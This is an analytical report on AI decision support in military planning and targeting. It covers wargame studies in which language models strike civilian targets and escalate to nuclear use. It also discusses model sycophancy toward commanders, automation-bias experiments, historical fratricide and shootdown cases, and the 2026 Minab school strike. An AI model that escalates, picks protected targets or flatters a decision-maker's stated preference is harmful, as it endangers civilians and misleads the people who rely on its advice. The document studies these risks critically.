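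The two researchers tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The defenders went to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while their aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. Without human help, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI programs. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other programs or the expert. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units.

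The expert steered his units with a mouse throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, which may explain its heavier losses. But much of COA-GPT's tactics came from the person giving it feedback, who told it to send both friendly aircraft against the enemy aircraft and to split most of the other units into two groups heading for the enemy artillery. COA-GPT therefore achieved its near-expert score with help from someone who already had a good plan.

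As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, the scoring also gave no points for seizing the objective, which was the mission's final purpose. The only ground that earned points was the far side of a bridge, so a force that crossed the river, destroyed the defenders and stopped would have lost no points.

The researchers want to replace the fixed defenders with opponents that have their own intentions and strategies. So far they have shown that a language model can quickly write usable orders against an enemy that hardly reacts.

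### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of planning software, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Two news reports on DASH describe different trials, so they can both be right even though their findings differ. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that some of the machine's plans would not work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported that the best software made fewer errors than people.

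| | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose aircraft and weapons for a given set of targets | Varied problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting Navy ship |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | Under a minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 19 minutes |
| Plans judged workable | Software about equal to people; 70% in one case | 97% for the best of six tools; 48% for people |

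The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiasm of the official press release on the second trial with the caution of Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project. The Pentagon reported accuracy "on par with human performance", while Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements could be true if the human plans were also flawed, which is plausible because fewer than half of the human plans in the third trial were workable.

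In the second trial, a plan was workable if it used suitable equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes the task as deciding which aircraft and weapons to use against a particular target. The general said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer needs some expertise to notice such mistakes. If she spends two minutes checking each of the ten plans, she will need 20 minutes, more than the human staff took to write three.

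In the case where 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure to more than 90 percent, according to the official account. Correcting one fault would thus have prevented more than two-thirds of the bad recommendations. Ten plans from the same program may therefore give a commander less protection than ten plans from different people, because one mistake can affect several of them.

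The figures for the third trial come from the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which describes the successful plans as "viable and tactically valid". The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and Breaking Defense does not report by what standard. The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The human participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work under pressure, while the company behind the best tool had carefully prepared the same material so that its software could read it.

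The comparison also sets the best of six tools against human planners as a group. A fairer comparison would include the best human team, or choose the winning tool on one set of problems and measure it on another. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and real staffs also face unfamiliar problems at short notice. The trial is good evidence that well-prepared software can help people keep track of fuel, distances and weapons. It is much weaker evidence about whether the plans would succeed, because a workable plan can still fail against an enemy who responds to it. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

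### Strikes on civilians in simulated wars

Researchers have also tested how language models act when the other side responds. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and a few games ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

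*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted this design to test whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 would attack targets that the law protects. In each simulation, one model controlled six invented countries in a 14-turn air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each turn, it chose three actions per country from a list of 30. Each model completed ten simulations per region, making 90 in total.

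Five actions on the list were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Five more were strikes on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces and may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
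| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically reliable. The region made little difference.

Drinkall also estimated the deaths from each type of strike by averaging the death tolls of three past attacks. A strike on a railway station counted as 30 deaths, for example, and one on a hospital as 210. Across all the models, the average for civilian and dual-use strikes rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He uses these numbers to compare models, not to forecast real casualties.

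The models were clearly avoiding civilian targets. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 selections, so a program picking at random would order 42 civilian strikes per simulation. Even LLaMA-3.1 averaged fewer than four. But the models did not avoid civilian targets reliably, and the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians altogether.

Drinkall acknowledges that the list itself may have encouraged violence, because half of the actions were military strikes. The list also made the unlawful options unusually easy to recognise. An officer can immediately reject a recommendation to bomb a "civilian hospital", but would find it much harder to catch a hospital mislabelled as a command post. The simulations therefore measure whether a model selects a forbidden target that is correctly identified, and they leave out the danger from false information.

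### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

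At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. None of the models ever selected any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war was rarer, and only Gemini selected it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game included random accidents that could make an action more extreme than the player had chosen. (Three of the paper's footnotes present these as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text attributes them to the accidents.)

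Deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. The result still matters for software that armed forces buy to speed up decisions, because a model that gives restrained advice in a test without time pressure may behave differently when told that time is running out.

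The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Mutual destruction applied only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so one side could win by choosing it alone. The game measured territory but not whether much of a country would be left to govern. In this it resembles the software that counted destroyed vehicles. A player that never made concessions may just have been trying to raise its score.

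The rules can't explain everything, though, because the same rules produced very different results depending on the model and the scenario. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing.

GPT-5.2 also looks much more restrained in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. For each escalation scenario, eight models had to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

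Repetition explains part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rules, the choice of models and the way each side reacted to the other. A model that passes a test of one-off answers could therefore still give dangerous advice over a long crisis.

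### Are people any better?

Supporters of machine advice can fairly object that these results depend on the prompts. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised one model's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect, with the average rate at 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. An earlier study by Touchent, which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

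This means no single percentage describes how aggressive a model is, but it does not make the models safer, because military staffs also write prompts. If two officers describe the same crisis in slightly different words and get different advice, the commander has a problem even if each answer seems reasonable.

Another objection is that the tested models are old. This applies most strongly to the work of Rivera and Drinkall, though companies have since replaced many of the models Payne tested too. Newer models may give better advice, but the August 2026 benchmark still found unstable answers more than two years after the first warnings, so buyers shouldn't assume that each new version has solved the problem.

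Simulations also have no real stakes. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by the researcher John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the human suffering. Emery was concerned with human players, who may take risks in a game that they would not take in war. The difference between a game and a war could be smaller for a language model, since it may receive both as a few pages of text. Payne suggests that fear restrained the American and Soviet leaders during the Cuban missile crisis, and a model may have no equivalent of that fear.

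Humans escalate too, so the most useful evidence compares people and models in the same crisis. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts, and that the models' decisions did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. The finding is a direct warning, but it comes from one kind of scenario and from models that are now old.

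None of the studies by Drinkall, Payne, or Jensen and colleagues included human players. History offers too few cases for comparison, because great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other and have come close in only a few crises. Payne notes that people may have avoided one by luck. So his 95 percent figure doesn't show that a model would be more likely than a president to start a nuclear war.

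### Asking twice, and asking for agreement

If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, a commander could learn its tendencies and allow for them. Jensen and colleagues tested for this consistency by asking each question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

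The models varied widely in consistency. Gemini gave five identical answers to 72 percent of the prompts, while DeepSeek did so for 25 percent. Gemini also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers, so consistency did not guarantee restraint.

Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A supplier could lower it to make the answers more consistent. But a commander might then see what looks like a firm recommendation, when more varied answers would have shown her that the model gave the options almost equal probability.

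When a model's answers vary, it is also easy to find support for a decision already made. Suppose a model recommends making a threat one time in five. An officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). If he forwards only that answer, the commander will not know that the model usually recommends something else.

A sycophantic model may give the officer the answer he seems to want the first time he asks. Sycophancy can arise because developers train models on human ratings, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Suppose a commander thinks her plan has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and the software approves 90 percent of sound plans but also 80 percent of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, its approval should raise her confidence only to 53 percent. If it approved just 20 percent of bad plans, its approval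 should raise her confidence to 82 percent.

The planning trials provide little evidence on whether the recommended responses are sound. Goecks and Waytowich tested whether COA-GPT would carry out two sensible instructions, but they did not test whether it would warn against a foolish one. A tool that closely follows a commander's wishes will do well in that kind of test even if it follows her bad ideas just as closely.

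A better test would present the same situation twice, once with a commander who says she favours attacking and once with one who says she favours waiting. Testers would count how often the recommendation changed to match. They would also need to repeat the identical question to measure ordinary inconsistency. For example, if the recommendation changed in 40 percent of cases when the commander's preference changed, but in 25 percent when nothing did, about 15 percentage points could be due to sycophancy.

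### When both sides take machine advice

Advice that looks moderate to one commander can be dangerous if the enemy receives similar advice. Suppose two countries each use software that recommends an alert level 10 percent above the other side's last one. If a false alarm raises one side's alert and the two sides then respond to each other in turn, the level nearly doubles after seven responses. If the software instead recommended 10 percent below the other side's level, the alert would fall by more than half after seven responses.

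The faster each side responds, the less time people have to notice the escalation. If each response takes a human staff half a day, the level of escalation doubles in three and a half days, and diplomats have time to call one another. If a busy officer using software can respond in ten minutes, it doubles in little more than an hour. During that time, each officer sees only a series of small increases, each of which seems justified by what the other side has just done.

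Payne's games offer some evidence that nuclear threats provoke this kind of response. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated on its next move only 25 percent of the time. After actual nuclear use, the figure was 18 percent. The games' rules favoured escalation, so the figures for a real crisis could be quite different.

About 86 percent of the games included at least one accident. The side that suffered the accident learned that it was unintended, but the opponent saw only a more extreme action and had to guess the reason. Real software can create the same confusion. If one country moves its missiles because of a faulty recommendation, the other has no obvious way to tell the fault from a decision to attack.

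Fast advice can also help. A program might find a way to protect troops without moving them forward, or show an anxious staff that the other side's exercise takes place every year. It could also recommend the restraint that the American officers showed during Able Archer, but only if its options included doing nothing and its scoring gave credit for a crisis that ended without a shot being fired.

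An armed force can look for dangerous reactions by running its software against a copy of the same software. But Payne's results suggest that a model may behave quite differently against a different model, and the force is unlikely to have a copy of the one its enemy uses.

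## Whether commanders catch the machine's errors

Having a person approve every strike, a safeguard that supporters of machine advice stress, protects civilians only if that person notices bad recommendations. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommended targets, 100 of them wrong, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors still approve 20 wrong targets, or 2 percent of all recommendations. Reviewers who catch only 10 percent approve 90 wrong targets, or 9 percent, almost as many as the 100 that would be approved without review.

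The same careful person could produce either result, depending on what she can check the recommendation against. She can notice an error only if some of her evidence conflicts with the recommendation. The share of errors she catches is therefore the share her evidence could expose, multiplied by the share of those she notices. Suppose she notices 80 percent of the errors her evidence could expose. If she has new pictures and separate reports that would expose every error, she catches 80 percent of all errors. But if she mostly reads the same records as the software, a mistake in those records will mislead her too. If her evidence could expose only one error in eight, she catches 10 percent, and perfect concentration would raise this only to 12.5 percent.

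Adding reviewers does little to catch errors that come from information all the reviewers share. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors. Fifty come from an outdated record that the reviewers also rely on, so none of them notices these errors. The other 50 come from misread pictures, and each reviewer independently catches 80 percent of those. One reviewer lets 60 errors through, two let 52 through, and three let about 50 through. The second and third reviewers together stop only about ten more errors, even though a form with three signatures looks much safer than a form with one.

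### Minutes per target

Reviewers also need time to look at whatever evidence they have. If 20 people share 1,000 targets over 12 hours, they have 14.4 minutes for each target (20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000), assuming they take no breaks, attend no meetings and don't check each other's work. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Katrina Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. With 5,000 targets, the same 20 people would have less than three minutes for each.

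These averages can make the review look more hurried than it is, because staffs often prepare targets long before a war. If analysts spent weeks on a headquarters building last year, the reviewer may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are like this and take five minutes each, the reviewers have 99 minutes for each of the other 100, which is enough for some real investigation.

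However, an old file can't show whether anything has changed since it was written. When staff spend five minutes on each old file, they save time on the targets whose records have had the most time to go out of date. Preparation helps most when those five minutes include checking recent information.

### Following bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to test for automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

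People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience of AI, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that greater knowledge corrects that overconfidence.

The study's main measure was how often people changed their answers, which includes changes from wrong to right. The participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. On average they got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. It is reasonable for people who are nearly guessing to take advice, especially from an adviser described in the survey as extensively tested.

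Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the answer by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide.

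The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. Judging by the number of rounds, both percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed the advice when it was wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, they estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

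This difference fits the expectation that trained people do better, but it does not show that military training was the reason. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right against 52 percent for the public. That first difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets may have differed in other, unmeasured ways. They were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

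The cadets also considered how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, as they should. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues report a much more worrying result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then with 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures in quick succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire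 a missile. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants reversed both right and wrong answers, but were less likely to reverse right ones. They were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. When the robot's answer matched theirs, they kept their answer about 98 percent of the time, so a match falsely reassured anyone who had started with the wrong answer.

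The participants' choices made sense given what they believed, so gullibility alone does not explain them. Suppose a student is right 72 percent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 percent of the time. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and she would expect it to be the robot in 61 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.28 against 0.2 × 0.72). She should therefore change her answer. In fact the robot was guessing, so it was right in only about 28 percent of disagreements.

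She had almost no way to discover this, because nobody told her which answers had been correct. A robot that was right 80 percent of the time would have given a different answer from hers in about four of the 12 rounds. The random one did so in six, and few people would notice the difference.

The two experiments probably differ partly because the cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, while participants in the drone mission had only their memory of a picture that had disappeared. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Both results still fit the idea that people resist bad advice better when they have their own evidence.

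### How much this resembles combat

Holbrook and colleagues write that their task does not at all resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. Real reviewers know their subject, can often ask a colleague, order another picture or consult a lawyer, and may have hours instead of seconds. Each difference should help them catch more errors than the experiments suggest.

Other differences could make real reviewers worse at catching errors. Participants answered only 10 or 12 questions, while a targeting staff may do the work for weeks with too little sleep. No participant had a superior waiting for more targets. The advice they received was also wrong about half the time, and people will probably trust a more reliable system more. Real reviews may be short too. Sources said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports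 of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect.

The participants' task also differed from a commander's. They identified things by sight, which is closest to the work of an analyst checking a yellow box. A commander with a one-page brief has to judge other people's conclusions, and neither experiment tested that. Kahn and colleagues add that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. A reviewer who carefully checks every warning about nearby civilians could still miss a building the system did not flag.

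The experiments therefore can't establish how often commanders would catch the formula's errors. They show that military students can resist some bad advice, and that people can follow random advice even when they think lives depend on the answer.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting correct recommendations. Suppose very suspicious reviewers catch 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations but reject 30 percent of the 900 good ones. They prevent 90 wrong strikes but pass up 270 correctly identified targets, some of which may be launchers that fire the next day. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. An armed force may therefore investigate its wrong strikes but learn little about the good recommendations its reviewers rejected.

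The refusal figures from the West Point experiment are weak evidence that people reject good AI advice, although they make refusals look like the larger problem. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. But only about half of all the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

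People do seem more suspicious of a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, several participants doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant advised by the robot reported following it blindly. But people don't always know what influenced them, and few would admit to following a machine blindly in a decision about lives.

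### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled civilian flight to Dubai, and killed everyone on board. The radar of the ship's Aegis air defence system tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the minutes before the launch from the ship's recordings.

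The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator picked up a brief transponder signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system.

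Another operator then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The recordings show that it was climbing the whole time and had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. Several crew members later recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Navy medical specialists suggested that the errors came from "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced they faced an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

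The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. His air defence adviser could have seen the true altitude on the console in front of him, but he didn't look because he trusted the men reporting it. Three others supported the report of a descent, but the investigation could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently, so their agreement may have added little information.

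Better evidence was available nearby. The captain of the USS Sides, a ship under the Vincennes captain's tactical control, later recalled judging that the same aircraft was no threat. An observer on the Sides described people shouting that it was a commercial flight. An officer on the Vincennes also told its captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge this.

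Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably, but they were judging an officer of their own military. The investigating admiral wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

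Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of people rejecting correct advice, and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official investigation contradicts this. The chairman wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that this still required human judgement. Aegis gave the crew the right altitude, and they misread it or never looked. In the formula, *v* was high and *d* was close to zero.

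### The Patriot losses of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The first mistake was in the software, which classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the mistake got past the crew. The software classified missiles partly by their flight path and whether they answered an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should recognise. Its programmers had used very broad criteria, based on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began descending towards its base. Its transponder also had a fault, probably in the power supply, that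 the pilot and navigator didn't know about.

The Patriot crew checked the software's classification but could hardly have discovered the error from the information they had. They sent the electronic challenge and received no answer. The software had classified the jet as a missile partly because of that missing answer, so the crew's check relied on the same broken transponder. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

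The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry calls the operators fully trained, while FlightGlobal, drawing on a US Central Command report, calls them newly trained. Both may be accurate, since someone can complete a course without much experience. In either case, the crew followed their training and the rules for self-defence. A commander who attributed the accident to one crew's automation bias would miss that the army had taught them to trust the system.

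Ten days later, Patriot missiles also killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying back to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification. The British inquiry examined only the Tornado, so its detailed findings can't explain White's death.

An instruction to trust the computer might have saved Flight 655, but a similar instruction helped lead the Patriot crew to destroy the Tornado. Both crews believed they were under attack and had only minutes to protect themselves, much less time than planners usually have to assess a building as a target. Even so, the two cases show that increasing or reducing trust is not a useful aim in itself, because the Vincennes crew needed to check a number they already had, while the Patriot crew needed information from another source.

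### Routine approval and loss of skill

Air defence crews rarely make such decisions, whereas a targeting staff may make hundreds in a week. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. The targeter found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

This is one man's experience, and GZERO Media does not report how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all of them were right, he was right to accept nearly all of them. His click may also have only moved a target to the next stage of checking. It is more troubling that he couldn't see the reasons for the recommendations, because without them he would have accepted a wrong target as readily as a right one.

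Repetition makes errors harder to catch, even for someone who can see the reasons. At 14.4 minutes per target, a reviewer handles 50 in a 12-hour day. If 1 percent are wrong, she sees an average of one error every two days, and she may not be told when she misses one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

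A more accurate machine can therefore lead reviewers to approve more wrong recommendations. Suppose an update cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 10 percent to 5 percent, but reviewers relax so much that they catch 50 percent of the errors instead of 80 percent. The wrong recommendations they approve then rise from 2 percent of all recommendations to 2.5 percent. This won't happen with every improvement, but an armed force that measures only the software's accuracy wouldn't notice if it did.

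Long use may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. An analyst who once searched whole pictures for vehicles may now spend her day confirming the boxes that software draws around them, and new colleagues may never learn to search without the boxes. Suppose 10 percent of recommendations are wrong. If this loss of skill reduced the share of errors that reviewers catch from 80 percent to 60 percent, wrong approvals would double from 2 to 4 percent of all recommendations, with no change in the software.

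There is little evidence that relying on software causes commanders and analysts to lose skills. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this deskilling as a risk, but none of the experiments described here measured it. It would develop over months or years, and the cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes. The Vincennes offers only an indirect comparison. Its captain normally left the console to his operators because he thought they were better trained to read it, and he had not lost a skill to software. But a commander who can't read the evidence depends on those who can, whatever the reason. An armed force could measure loss of skill by giving its analysts some cases without the software every few months and checking whether their results got worse.

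### Training, time and independent information

Training mainly affects *d*, the share of visible errors that people notice. The cadets' results suggest that people can notice more of them with the right preparation, but the Patriot crew's training worked against this by teaching them to fire early. One can therefore tell little from the length of a course without also knowing whether the students practised with false alarms and with software that made errors.

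Extra time helps if people use it to look at evidence that could reveal the error. The adviser on the Vincennes needed only a few seconds to read the altitude. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, giving them new evidence. But a reviewer who has only an outdated file on a building may find nothing wrong, however long they spend reading it.

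Independent information raises *v*, and without it training and time can achieve little. The information also has to reach the person who decides, early enough and in a form that she will notice. The judgement made aboard another ship, the Sides, was correct but did not stop the launch.

This evidence better supports the view that machine advice is useful within limits than the claim that human approval makes the advice safe. It also supports critics who say training alone isn't enough.

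## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children were in class. The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and American target records still listed the site as a military facility. Planners had put the site through Maven. The case lets readers trace one wrong profile through to its result, although the Pentagon has not published its investigation and much of the inside account comes from anonymous officials.

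### The death toll

In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final death toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Of the 120 pupils killed, 73 were boys, although news reports often call the school a girls' school.

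Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name and reconstructed their family trees, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor counted pupils, so the three extra children may not have been enrolled at the school. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The totals of 156 and 157 are probably more reliable, because they come from counts that list the victims by category or by name.

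### How the school stayed on a target list

Most of what outsiders know about decisions inside the military comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources took part in the Pentagon's inquiry, so they were well placed to know. But they chose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot check their account against the inquiry's report.

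| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and new entrances separated the school from the base | Commercial satellite pictures |
| 2018 | The site had painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Commercial satellite pictures |
| 2019 | An analyst noted the changes in a system with no link to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
| Before the war | Staff fed the site into Maven with its old military classification | Unnamed officials |
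| Before the war | The site emerged as a recommended first-day target, and staff did in minutes much of the list preparation that once took hours | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | No member of a civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Somebody may or may not have vetted the intelligence or compared old and new pictures | Unknown |
| 28 February | Tomahawks hit the school | Weapons experts' identification of the missile, and an initial US inquiry |

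The first two rows are hard to dispute. Military Times reports Amnesty International's finding that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, which fits with builders finishing the work by 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found plenty of other public evidence of the school.

There is also good evidence that the United States was responsible, although its government has not formally admitted it. On 4 March the Pentagon showed reporters a map that marked a strike where Minab is. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had by then found American forces likely responsible. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested within days that the cause was outdated targeting information.

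The outdated entry was in MIDB, the database that target planners used, and the correction was in another database that they didn't see. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew attention to long-standing faults in 2020, so this kind of failure was known before Minab.

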